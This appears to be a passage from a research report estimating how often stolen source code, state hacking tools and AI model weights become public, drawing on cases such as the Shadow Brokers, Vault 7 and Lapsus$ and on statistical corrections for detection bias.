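OpenAI also alleges that an employee who returned to Apple sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, some just after midnight on his last day. The files included detailed images of an unreleased device. Apple said it searched and found none of OpenAI's information, and the court has made no findings (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026)).

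None of the material in these disputes is known to have become public. A rival AI company would probably learn more from an engineer's notes on training methods than from a copy of another company's weights. If the rival sold access to a stolen model, customers might recognise it, as users recognised Miqu.

### What court statistics can show

Almeling and colleagues (2010) examined 394 trade secret cases with written opinions from US federal courts, combining a sample from 1950 to 2007 with the cases from 2008. In more than 85% of them, the alleged thief was the owner's employee or business partner. In their later study of 358 state appeals from 1995 to 2009, the share was 93%.

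Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act are a smaller group. Kim (2021) studied 190 cases from 1996 to 2020, with 276 defendants, mainly to see whether prosecutors treated people of Asian descent more harshly. The main results of these studies don't include how many secrets became public, so they can't show what share did.

A conviction also doesn't show that the secret reached anyone else, because the law punishes the taking and a court may never need to find out what the thief did with the secret. Before his trial, Ding argued that economic espionage requires actual disclosure, but Chhabria rejected this, according to Courthouse News.

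The high share of known defendants partly reflects how lawsuits work. An owner can sue an engineer who left for a competitor but can do little against an anonymous intruder. Owners also have more reason to sue if the secret hasn't become public, because a court can then order a rival to stop using it. A rival may also have money to pay damages, as Uber did, while an anonymous person who posts code on a forum probably doesn't. An owner who sues also has to describe the secret to the court, usually in sealed documents, and may prefer a quiet settlement.

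Court records could understate how often insiders' thefts end in publication. Suppose, using invented numbers, that employers discover 100 thefts by insiders, 20 of which end in publication. If the owners sue over 30% of the thefts that stay private but only 10% of the published ones, court records will contain 24 private cases and 2 published ones, and the publication share will appear to be about 8% instead of 20%.

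Undiscovered insider thefts would push the true share back down, and Ding's case suggests that there could be many. None of the six cases in the table clearly led to publication, which is good evidence that insiders with commercial plans rarely publish, but much weaker evidence about insiders in general.

### Insiders who did publish

Part of Twitter's source code was on GitHub, apparently for several months, before GitHub removed it in March 2023 at Twitter's request. The user who posted it was called FreeSpeechEnthusiast, probably a dig at Elon Musk, who had bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed thousands of employees. The New York Times reported that Twitter's managers suspected someone who had left in 2022. Twitter asked a court to make GitHub identify the user, but no name has become public, so the suspicion that an insider did it remains unconfirmed.

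Yandex's source code became public in a leak that a former manager blamed on an employee with political motives. Apple's iBoot code also became public after an employee copied it, though that employee only meant to help some friends.

None of these people is known to have had a competing product or a new employer who wanted the code. They gave up no commercial advantage by publishing it, and they could gain attention, revenge or the gratitude of friends. Levandowski had access to thousands of valuable files, but publishing them would not have helped him win any quarrel. A dismissed employee with the same access might have posted them. An AI company assessing whether an insider would publish its weights should therefore pay attention to angry or idealistic employees as well as those leaving for a competitor.

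## State hacking tools that were stolen and sometimes published

Intelligence agencies and their contractors write secret software for breaking into computers, and thieves sometimes steal it. In 2016 and 2017 an anonymous group published a large collection of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and attackers soon used one to disrupt companies and hospitals around the world. Other stolen tools went to a Russian broker or stayed with foreign spies.

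### What an exploit is and why secrecy makes it valuable

An exploit uses a mistake in someone else's software to do something its maker never intended. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, analyzes an NSA exploit code-named EpMe, which relied on a mistake in how Windows handled printing. Windows let an ordinary program supply part of the software that prepares a page for the printer. EpMe used this to give Windows a forged description of a drawing brush. Windows followed the description without checking it and ran the attacker's code with full control of the computer. The attacker first needed another way into the computer, because EpMe worked only from inside it.

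An exploit, like a flaw that spies find in stolen source code, is most valuable while it stays secret. Once it is public, the software's maker can release a patch, and security companies can update their products to detect it.

Many people install patches late, so a public exploit is still useful to criminals who don't care whose computers they break into. It is much less useful to a spy who wants to read one ministry's email, because a well-run ministry will have installed the patch.

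### The Shadow Brokers' failed auction

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools. In August 2016 it posted a free sample, mostly tools for attacking firewalls and other network equipment, and invited bids for the rest. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, security companies' name for a hacking team widely believed to belong to the NSA. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, dated the first files to autumn 2013, so they were almost three years old when the group posted them.

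Losing bidders in the auction would not get their money back, and if the bids reached about half a billion dollars, the group would release the remaining files to everyone. Fortune (2016) reported that the auction had received about $24 after the first few days, and that most people thought it was a way to get attention. The largest payment by early January 2017 was about $9,000, according to CyberScoop's *Someone bid $9,000 worth of bitcoin for supposed NSA exploits*.

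On 8 January the group published a list of Windows tools for sale. A few days later it announced that it was giving up unless somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins (SecurityWeek, *Shadow Brokers “Retire” Awaiting Offer of 10,000 Bitcoins for Cache of Exploits*). On 8 April it released the password to the files it had tried to auction. Clary (2017), in *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper*, took this as an apparent protest against a US missile strike on Syria and thought that the affair might be over. Four days after Clary's article, the group published the Windows tools, which did far more damage than anything it had released before.

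Microsoft had patched most of the flaws on 14 March, a month before that release. Schneier says the NSA warned the company. The January list would have made clear which tools were about to come out.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

One of the published exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without anyone clicking on anything, so it was well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

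On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 300,000 computers. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The US government later blamed North Korea. On 27 June, Russia's military launched NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. It started in Ukraine, through an update to an accounting program, and spread inside companies' networks partly through EternalBlue. Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so both attacks depended on people who had not installed it.

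Estimates of WannaCry's cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $8 billion. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* took its headline figure from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, and mentioned that other groups expected much lower losses. Two months later, Reuters (2017) reported a figure of $8 billion in a story about a report Cyence co-wrote. Both high figures may therefore come from Cyence, and neither is a count of actual losses.

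NotPetya probably cost more. The White House said it caused "billions of dollars in damage", according to Reuters (2018), and a former White House adviser later confirmed to Wired that the government's internal estimate was more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports, citing the security company ESET, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That is more likely a share of infected computers than of money lost, since several of the largest known losses were at multinational companies based elsewhere.

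The Shadow Brokers were only partly to blame for this damage. NotPetya also spread by collecting passwords from the computers it infected, so it would have done serious damage without EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit. WannaCry depended on EternalBlue much more heavily. Most of the victims had no connection to the NSA, whereas publishing a game's source code mainly hurts the company that wrote it.

### Why a hostile state might publish

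Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. Schneier suspected a state, mainly because he had ruled out other explanations. He reasoned that a whistleblower would probably have published sooner and chosen documents showing what the NSA was doing and to whom, instead of attack code, and that criminals would have used the tools themselves. Few countries could hack the NSA, and Schneier thought only Russia and China among them would be willing to publish what they took, though China was trying to improve its relations with the United States at the time.

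Many people suspected Russia from the start. In the summer of 2016 the US government was considering how to respond to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which it blamed on Russia. Releasing a few of the NSA's tools could have been a warning that more would follow if the US retaliated.

Schneier saw a problem with this theory, which is that the tools were "much more valuable if kept secret". Russia could have used them to attack other countries and to detect the NSA's operations at home. That is also why spies normally keep stolen source code private. But a state may care about hurting its rival as well as about using what it stole:

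gain from publishing = harm to the rival + value of the warning − remaining private use of the tools − cost of any retaliation

By 2016, the stolen tools were probably becoming less useful to keep private. They were several years old, and other people could find the same flaws at any time. The NSA may also have known that it had lost some of them. Schneier quotes a Washington Post report that officials discovered a breach of the agency's hacking tools in the summer of 2015, although it is unclear whether this was related to the Shadow Brokers. Once the NSA knew about a theft, it could warn software makers whenever it liked, which would soon make the thief's copies much less useful.

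Publication was not free for Russia either, since WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at its own interior ministry.

The files could also have reached the public without a state's help. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home some 50 terabytes of data over two decades. Martin can't have written the Shadow Brokers' later messages, because he was in custody. But someone could have hacked him, and Schneier points out that this would not have required a state's skills. No public evidence shows that the group's files came from Martin. He received nine years in prison in 2019 for keeping secret documents.

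A state's involvement is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if Russia was responsible, the case is an exception, since the code that states took from Google, Microsoft and F5 is not known to have become public. A state that stole a rival country's leading AI model would also have to decide whether to publish it. Publishing the weights could eliminate much of the developer's lead, but it would give the model to every other country.

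### Vault 7 and Hacking Team

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began to release files about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The first batch contained 8,761 documents and files. They came from Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had helped write such tools and had quarrelled with colleagues and managers. He copied the files from a backup in April 2016, about eleven months before WikiLeaks began publishing them. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

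WikiLeaks published manuals and internal web pages but held back most of the code. It said it would not distribute "armed" cyberweapons until there was agreement on how to make them safe. It did release the source code of two tools that were not exploits: Marble, which disguised who had written a piece of malware, and later Hive, which the CIA used to communicate with computers it had infected. No attack on the scale of WannaCry is known to have come from these files, probably in part because WikiLeaks withheld the exploits. Schneier noted that the Shadow Brokers did not take the same care.

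The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. An internal review in October 2017 concluded that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not have known.

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. In July 2015 a hacker called Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code, emails and exploits. He objected to the company's sales to governments that spied on journalists and activists. He later wrote a guide to how he had broken in. There is no sign that he tried to sell the code.

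Hacking Team's leaked files revealed flaws in Flash, a browser add-on that most computers then had. Criminals began using the first of these within days, and Adobe, which made Flash, released a patch three days after the leak. Some of the source code was useful for much longer. In 2020 the security company Kaspersky found spyware built partly from it.

### Tools that stayed private

The American security company FireEye announced in December 2020 that a state had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. These tools imitated the methods of real attackers, and none relied on a zero-day. The theft was part of the Russian operation that also reached Microsoft's source code.

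Without waiting to see whether the thieves would publish the tools, FireEye released more than 300 rules that help security software recognise them. This made the tools less useful to anyone who had a copy. FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools, and no public copy is known. The Russians would have gained little by publishing, because the tools exploited no secret flaws whose exposure would have hurt the US government, and FireEye had already admitted the theft.

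A commercial motive is much clearer in the case of Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. CyberScoop identifies the employer, which prosecutors did not name. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which he sold to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

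In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price of the exploits at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the employer's loss at $35 million. Williams's written contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for continuing support. Publishing the exploits would have ended those further payments, because the buyer would not have needed support for tools that no longer worked.

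The US Department of the Treasury announced sanctions against the broker, Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing, in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026). MeriTalk reported that, according to the Treasury, Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. At least three parties outside Trenchant's approved customers therefore had copies: Williams, the broker and the buyer. All of them had a reason to keep them secret, and the exploits are not known to have become public.

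Williams found a buyer willing to pay millions for eight components. The Shadow Brokers had a much larger collection, but the largest known payment in their auction was about $9,000. Williams could offer current tools, and his job made it easy to believe they were genuine. He could also offer the broker secrecy, whereas the Shadow Brokers had already told the world, including the NSA, what they had.

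Exploits can spread among several groups without becoming public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that three groups used in 2025. Google first saw parts of it in February, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

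The Coruna kit did not work on fully updated iPhones, so it had probably lost most of its value to the first users. Google thinks there may be an active market for "second hand" exploits, but it could not tell how Coruna had spread. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers suspect the kit was built in the United States. Someone may have sold it legally at first, so it should not be counted as a theft without better evidence.

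### Chinese copies of the NSA's tools

At least two Chinese groups used versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported on one of these groups, which it calls Buckeye. The earliest attack Symantec found was against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Both attacks installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA back door that the Shadow Brokers released 379 days after the Hong Kong attack.

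Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the group's use of the tools from these attacks, but the group may have obtained them much earlier. Its version of DoublePulsar probably came from a different source than the published one, because it could handle newer releases of Windows and was better disguised.

Symantec thought Buckeye most likely captured the tools when the NSA used them. An exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, so a target that records its network traffic may end up with a copy. This would explain why Buckeye apparently had only a few of the tools and never used FuzzBunch, the program that the NSA's hackers used to manage them. FuzzBunch would not have been sent to the target. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had broken into a poorly protected NSA server or got the tools from an insider. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* carried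 Symantec's statement that it had never before seen a group recover unknown tools used against it and use them to attack others.

Buckeye's attack combined a flaw that the NSA's tools also used with a second flaw that they did not. Symantec reported the second flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019. Someone was still using Buckeye's version of the tools in late 2018, more than a year after the group seemed to disappear.

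The evidence on the other group, APT31, comes from the program code. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that APT31 had been using, after a security team at the defence company Lockheed Martin reported it. Itkin and Cohen, who named APT31's exploit Jian, later searched for other programs that contained an unusual table from it. The search led them to the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers had published, particularly EpMe.

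Two teams finding the same flaw independently would not explain the programs' other similarities. Both programs arranged their forged data in memory in the same way. They also shared arbitrary details that had no effect on the attack, such as a window named "h" and a document name made of two characters that mean nothing together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

Several mistakes in Jian suggest that APT31 copied it from the NSA's EpMe. For example, Jian contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's programmers had a reason to write them, because EpMe shared code with another exploit that worked on Windows 2000. APT31 seems to have copied the instructions without realizing they were useless.

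Itkin and Cohen dated Jian from the timestamps that programming tools had recorded in its files. The exploit was dated 27 October 2014, and the program wrapped around it was dated 6 May 2015. Programmers can fake timestamps, but a folder name recorded in the file also pointed to 2015. Microsoft patched the flaw that Jian used a month before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe, so the order of events doesn't depend on these dates alone.

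It is less clear whether APT31 stole anything. Itkin and Cohen found traces of both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe in Jian, and concluded that the group had the actual program files, not just a recording of network traffic. APT31 could have captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was watching, or it could have broken into the NSA's own infrastructure. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, calls it a theft, but only breaking into the NSA's infrastructure would clearly be one, since someone who keeps a copy of an exploit that arrived on their own computer hasn't broken in anywhere.

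### Private for years, then public

| Tools | Obtained | Published | Who obtained them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's EpMe | By October 2014 | April 2017, by the Shadow Brokers | APT31 | Used privately; theft not established |
| Hacking Team's spyware | By July 2015 | July 2015 | Phineas Fisher | Published |
| NSA's DoublePulsar | By March 2016 | April 2017, by the Shadow Brokers | Buckeye | Used privately; probably captured |
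| NSA tools | 2013 or later | August 2016 to April 2017 | Unknown | Published, perhaps only in part |
| CIA tools and documents | April 2016 | March to November 2017 | Joshua Schulte | Published in part |
| FireEye's testing tools | 2020 | No known publication | Russian intelligence, according to the US | No known use |
| Trenchant's exploits | 2022 to 2025 | No known publication | Peter Williams | Sold privately |

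In 2015, the NSA and at least one Chinese group, APT31, could use EpMe against a company. APT31 had its copy for almost two and a half years before the public did. A count of which secrets became public would correctly record EpMe as published, but it would not show who had it before then. Anyone counting thefts in July 2016 would not have known that outsiders had any of the NSA's tools.

The Shadow Brokers did not get their copy from APT31 or Buckeye, as far as anyone knows. Outsiders can obtain the same secret several times by different routes, and one group's decision to publish is weak evidence of what the others would have done. A good record would therefore list separately each time the material is known to have been taken, and give both the date outsiders first had it and the date it became public.

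Publication can also go unnoticed, as it did with Opera's browser code. The Shadow Brokers' files included another Windows exploit, EpMo, which used a flaw that Microsoft quietly patched in May 2017. Itkin and Cohen believe they were the first to mention EpMo publicly, in 2021, after it had been publicly available on GitHub for almost four years.

The length of the private phase matters even more for AI models, because they go out of date quickly. If thieves kept a leading model to themselves for two years and then posted it, the case would count as a publication, even though the public would get the model only after newer ones had overtaken it.

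## How often each kind of theft ended in publication

In the thefts described so far, hobbyists, activists and extortionists usually published what they stole. No state, and no insider seeking money or a better job, clearly did so. Measuring this difference requires a new count, because no dataset found so far gives the share of source code thefts that ended in publication.

### What existing datasets record

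A yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon defines a data breach as confirmed disclosure of data "to an unauthorized party". Russian spies reading Microsoft's code and an anonymous user posting Twitch's code on 4chan would both meet that definition.

Many investigators describe incidents with a shared scheme called VERIS. According to VERIS's *Security Attributes*, none of the scheme's fields for stolen data covers later publication. One field records whether an outsider saw the data, and investigators should enter "Potentially" there if a company accidentally puts private files on a public website and nobody is known to have looked. VCDB, an open database that uses VERIS, is not a random sample. Its 1,996 entries for 2016 include 516 healthcare cases that its compilers selected deliberately.

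Ransomware leak sites provide more cases. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* studied 12,250 victims that 134 groups had listed between February 2020 and March 2024. But groups usually post a victim's name first and the files later, so a listing doesn't show that the files were published. The sites also omit victims who paid before the group named them. WeLiveSecurity warns that these sites show only what criminals choose to "advertise".

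*Top Source Code Leaks, 2020-2026*, a list by the security company Cycode, is the closest match in subject. It mixes thefts with accidents, such as Samsung engineers pasting source code into ChatGPT. It includes recent thefts from GitHub (about 3,800 internal repositories), Dell and Red Hat, but omits whether the code became public. It also lists Lapsus$ as having taken Uber's source code, which the Cyber Safety Review Board's account does not support.

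### Counting rules

The count below uses only cases from the earlier sections and follows four rules:

- One case is everything that one thief or group took from one owner in one campaign. The Nintendo files count once, although they came out in many batches, while the eight companies that lost code to Lapsus$ count as eight cases.
- Partial publication counts as publication, as with Nvidia.
- *Private* means used, sold or given to a chosen recipient without publication, and *unresolved* means no known use.
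- Accidental exposures, such as the Claude Code leak, do not count.

The count also leaves out material that may not have been stolen, including the Windows 2000 and Windows XP code, Opera's Presto, Twitter's code and Valve's 2026 files. All of it became public, so including it would raise the overall share.

This report classifies insiders by motive. An employee who leaked code out of anger, politics or friendship counts as a hobbyist or activist, and one who wanted money or a better job counts as an insider seeking gain. Nobody knows who took Symantec's code in 2006, so that case counts as extortion, based on the people who threatened the company in 2012.

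| Who took the material | Cases | Published | Private | Unresolved | Share published | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and activists | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 85% | 58–96% |
| Extortionists | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Insiders seeking gain | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 0–35% |
| States | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| Other or unknown thieves | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 6–79% |
| Authorised recipients (not thefts) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 41–93% |

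These are the cases in each row:

- **Hobbyists and activists:** Half-Life 2, Nintendo, Game Freak, Guilty Gear Strive, Cisco, Twitch, Yandex, iBoot, NovelAI, Hacking Team and the CIA (published); Suno (private); Xbox Underground's theft from Microsoft (unresolved).
- **Extortionists:** CD Projekt, Electronic Arts, Insomniac, Symantec, Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft, Globant and two thefts from Rockstar (published); Riot, BT, T-Mobile and SASCAR (unresolved).
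- **Insiders seeking gain:** AMSC, Micron and Trenchant (private); Goldman Sachs, IBM, Waymo and Google (unresolved).
- **States:** Google, Microsoft in 2020, F5 and FireEye (unresolved).
- **Other or unknown thieves:** the Shadow Brokers' NSA tools (published); Lineage II (private); Fireworks AI (unresolved).
- **Authorised recipients:** Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9, LLaMA, Miqu, the Windows Shared Source Kit and the Counter-Strike code (published); OPT-175B and GPT-SW3 (private).

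For authorised recipients, each case is an owner's decision to hand out files, so the 75% is not the share of thefts that ended in publication. It probably overstates how often gated access fails, because successes get little attention.

Some of the other entries are debatable. If Micron's secrets did come out through patent applications, one in seven insider thefts (14%) would have ended in publication. Google, Waymo and Micron lost mainly documents and designs, and if those three were excluded, none of the remaining four insider thefts would have ended in publication.

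### How wide the intervals are

With so few cases, chance alone could move the shares a long way. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples. For *k* published cases out of *n*, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

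For the extortionists, *k* is 10 and *n* is 14, so *p* is 0.714 and *z*²/*n* is 3.84/14, or 0.274. The centre is (0.714 + 0.137)/1.274 = 0.668. The half-width is 1.96/1.274 × √(0.0146 + 0.0049) = 0.215. The interval runs from 0.453 to 0.883, or 45% to 88%.

A share of 0% is a poor forecast for states and insiders, because a handful of cases can't show that publication is impossible. A simple alternative is to add one imaginary published case and one imaginary unpublished case, which turns *k* published cases out of *n* into a forecast of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/9, or 11%, for insiders and 1/6, or 17%, for states.

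The intervals understate the real uncertainty. The formula assumes that cases are independent and drawn at random, but Lapsus$ was responsible for eight of the 14 extortion cases. The stolen code became public in five of those eight cases and in five of the other six. Every row also leaves out thefts that nobody knows about.

### Why one pooled rate would mislead

Across the five rows of thefts, 22 of 41 cases (54%) ended in publication, with an interval from 39% to 68%. This combined figure is less useful than the separate rows, although it looks more precise.

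The pooled share of 54% depends heavily on how many cases of each kind are in the count. If researchers discovered ten more state thefts that had stayed private, it would fall to 43% (22 out of 51), even though thieves' behavior had not changed. The pooled rate overstates the risk of publication for a company worried about spies and understates it for a game studio worried about fans.

The differences between the rows are also too large to be due to chance. If every theft had a 54% chance of publication, 11 insider and state thefts would all stay unpublished only about once in 5,000 tries.

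### From one day to six years

Ten of the published thefts have usable dates for both the theft and the first publication:

| Material | Time until first publication | Time until the last or fullest known release, if later |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models | About a day | |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Less than a month | 15 months |
| Half-Life 2 | 13 days | |
| Nintendo's files | About 2 months | Over 3 years |
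| Game Freak's files | About 2 months | 14 months |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | About 4 months | |
| Yandex | Probably 11 months | |
| CIA tools and documents | About 11 months | 19 months |
| Apple's iBoot | Between 1 and 2 years | |
| Symantec's pcAnywhere | Between 5 and 6 years | |

The median is about three months. Six of the ten were at least partly public within about four months, and eight within a year. The fullest release often came much later, so an owner who sees a small sample online may still have time to prepare for the rest.

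This table makes publication look faster than it is, because it can include only thefts whose material has already been published. It leaves out, for example, code stolen in 2020 that won't be posted until 2030.

### Thefts that may still become public

A case is right-censored when observation stops before the outcome has had time to happen. Someone counting cases in April 2021 would have recorded the Cyberpunk theft as unpublished, but the stolen material became public two months later.

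Suppose thieves steal 100 programs on the same day, 50 of them eventually become public, and those 50 follow the timing in the table. The measured share that had become public would be 30% after four months, 40% after a year, and 50% only after about six years.

One remedy is to count each theft only for the time it could be observed. Suppose researchers have followed ten thefts for at least a year, and four became public in the first year, so 60% stayed private. Of the other six, only three happened long enough ago to be followed for a second year. One of those became public in that year, so two-thirds stayed private. The chance of staying private for two years is then 60% × 2/3 = 40%, so 60% become public within two years. Dividing the five known publications by the ten thefts would give 50%.

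This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that recent thefts will turn out like older ones. That may be wrong if thieves' habits change.

Nineteen of the 41 thefts have no known publication. Nine of those happened since the start of 2021, so the stolen material has had less than six years to become public. The nine include all four unresolved extortion cases, so the share of extortion cases ending in publication could still rise from 71% to 100%. That is unlikely, partly because the FBI seized Lapsus$'s only known copy of T-Mobile's code. The Google login code and Goldman Sachs trading code taken in 2009 could also still come out, but after 17 years they would probably be mainly of historical interest.

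Ransomware cases show that a short record can mislead. Coveware notes that it took "a long measurement period" to learn that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete. Gangs also break up before they have dealt with everything they stole. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 70 days in 2022, down from 265 days in 2020. In their own study, 17 groups had an active leak page when the authorities acted against them, and seven of those groups stopped operating. The stolen files those seven had not published may be gone, or a former member may still have them.

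### What goes with publication

Motive best separates the thefts that ended in publication from those that did not. Hobbyists and activists published in 11 of 13 cases, while states and insiders seeking gain published in none of 11. The two exceptions among hobbyists and activists were the hacker who gave Suno's files to a journalist and the curious members of Xbox Underground. The Shadow Brokers did publish, so they would be an exception among states if they worked for Russia.

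However, the motive is partly a guess based on the outcome. The people who took the files of Twitch, NovelAI, Game Freak and Arc System Works are unidentified, and they count as hobbyists or activists largely because they gave the files away. Without these four cases, the share is seven out of nine, or 78%, which is still far above the share for insiders and states.

The number of people with a copy also seems to matter. The Half-Life 2, Nintendo, iBoot and Grand Theft Auto V files all reached the public at least partly through people who got them from the thief. Twitch's files may have come out without being shared first. But at least three parties had the exploits stolen from Trenchant, and two Chinese groups used NSA tools before anyone published them. Every holder in those cases had a reason to keep quiet. An extra copy is therefore much more likely to become public if a fan holds it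 than if a spy does.

Thefts from game companies led to publication more often than other thefts, but most of the difference comes from who the thieves were rather than how useful the material was to hobbyists. Nine of the 11 thefts from game companies led to publication (82%), compared with 13 of the other 30 (43%). Those 30 include all 11 thefts by states and insiders, none of which led to publication. Without them, the rate for the other thefts rises to 68% (13 of 19). Counting one borderline case, Xbox Underground's theft of code from Microsoft, as a game theft narrows the gap to 75% against 72%.

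The stolen code for the games Lineage II and League of Legends has no confirmed public copy. Cisco's router code and Yandex's search code became public, although few people could run them at home. Popular demand may still speed up publication or attract more thieves.

Age can make stolen material more or less likely to be published. Old code is worth less to whoever has it, which may explain why the NSA's tools came out when they did and why nobody kept pcAnywhere's code secret once the extortion failed. Google's login code, however, still hasn't appeared after 17 years. Fans most want new material. Someone stole NovelAI's model three days after its release as a product, and the code of Pokémon Legends: Z-A came out in the month the game went on sale.

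Refusal to pay is the hardest feature to test because none of the 14 extortion victims is known to have paid, which leaves no known payers for comparison. Five owners of stolen code are known to have refused to pay. The code became public in three of those cases (CD Projekt, Electronic Arts and Nvidia) but not in the other two (BT and Riot).

Figures for other kinds of data help a little. The ransomware gang Cl0p has repeatedly stolen files from many organisations at once through flaws in widely used software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the gang's 2021 campaign and about 2.5% in the MOVEit campaign of 2023. Coveware recorded no payments in the Cleo campaign of 2024. If gangs always published after a refusal, the share of victims whose data was published should have risen from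 about 75% to nearly 100%.

But gangs don't always publish. *Ransomware Groups* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that a gang called Akira never released the data of some victims it had listed who had not paid, possibly because it had never stolen any. LockBit once had so many victims that its computers could not put all their files online. According to Rapid7, when negotiations fail, some gangs first try to auction the data, then typically publish whatever they can't sell, much as Electronic Arts' attackers did.

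Krebs on Security described earlier research by Coveware in which some victims who paid a ransom may have had their data published anyway.

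## Why known cases overstate the share of thefts that become public

The count of 41 thefts, 54% of which ended in publication, includes only thefts that somebody discovered and described in public. A theft is much more likely to be discovered and described if the stolen material is published. If an anonymous user posts a company's source code on 4chan, strangers recognise it, journalists write about it and the owner has to respond. A thief who uses the code privately wants to keep the theft secret, and an owner who notices may also prefer to stay quiet, because an announcement could frighten customers and invite lawsuits.

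The Lapsus$ case shows how large this bias can be. Without evidence from the group's private chats and a criminal trial, an observer would have counted five source code thefts, all followed by publication, and put the share at 100% instead of 63%.

### Correcting the share

Let *s* be the true share of thefts that end in publication. Let *d1* be the chance that the public hears of a theft whose material was published, and *d2* the chance that it hears of one whose material stayed private. Out of *N* thefts, the public then knows of *N* × *s* × *d1* published ones and *N* × (1 − *s*) × *d2* private ones. The share among known cases is therefore:

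observed share = *s*·*d1* / (*s*·*d1* + (1 − *s*)·*d2*)

Suppose there are 1,000 thefts and the stolen material is published in 5% of them. If the public hears of all 50 of those thefts but only 10% of the other 950, it knows of 145 thefts, 50 of which ended in publication. The observed share is about 34%, almost seven times the true share.

It is easier to work backwards with odds, which here means the number of published thefts for each private one. Dividing the known published thefts by the known private ones gives:

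true odds = observed odds × *d2*/*d1*

If 70% of known thefts ended in publication, the observed odds of publication are 70/30, or 2.33. With the same detection rates as before, the true odds are 0.233, so about 19% of all thefts (0.233/1.233) ended in publication.

Only the ratio of the two detection rates matters. If journalists missed half of the published thefts and half of the private ones, the observed share would stay the same. The next table shows the true share for several ratios, including one where private thefts are a hundredth as likely to be detected as published ones.

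| Observed share | *d2*/*d1* = 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (the 41 thefts) | 37% | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% | 19% | 2% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 47% | 8% |

Different kinds of theft need different ratios, because an extortionist has to contact the victim and a spy doesn't. Each known case stands for 1/*d* real ones, where *d* is the detection rate, or the share of thefts of that kind that the public hears about. If the public hears of one in 20 private thefts by states, for example, each known case represents 20. The detection rates below are invented, and *d1* is 100% throughout.

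| Who took the material | Known published | Known unpublished | Assumed *d2* | Implied unpublished | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and activists | 11 | 2 | 20% | 10 | 85% | 52% |
| Extortionists | 10 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 71% | 56% |
| Insiders seeking gain | 0 | 7 | 10% | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| States | 0 | 4 | 5% | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Other or unknown thieves | 1 | 2 | 10% | 20 | 33% | 5% |
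| All | 22 | 19 | | 188 | 54% | 10% |

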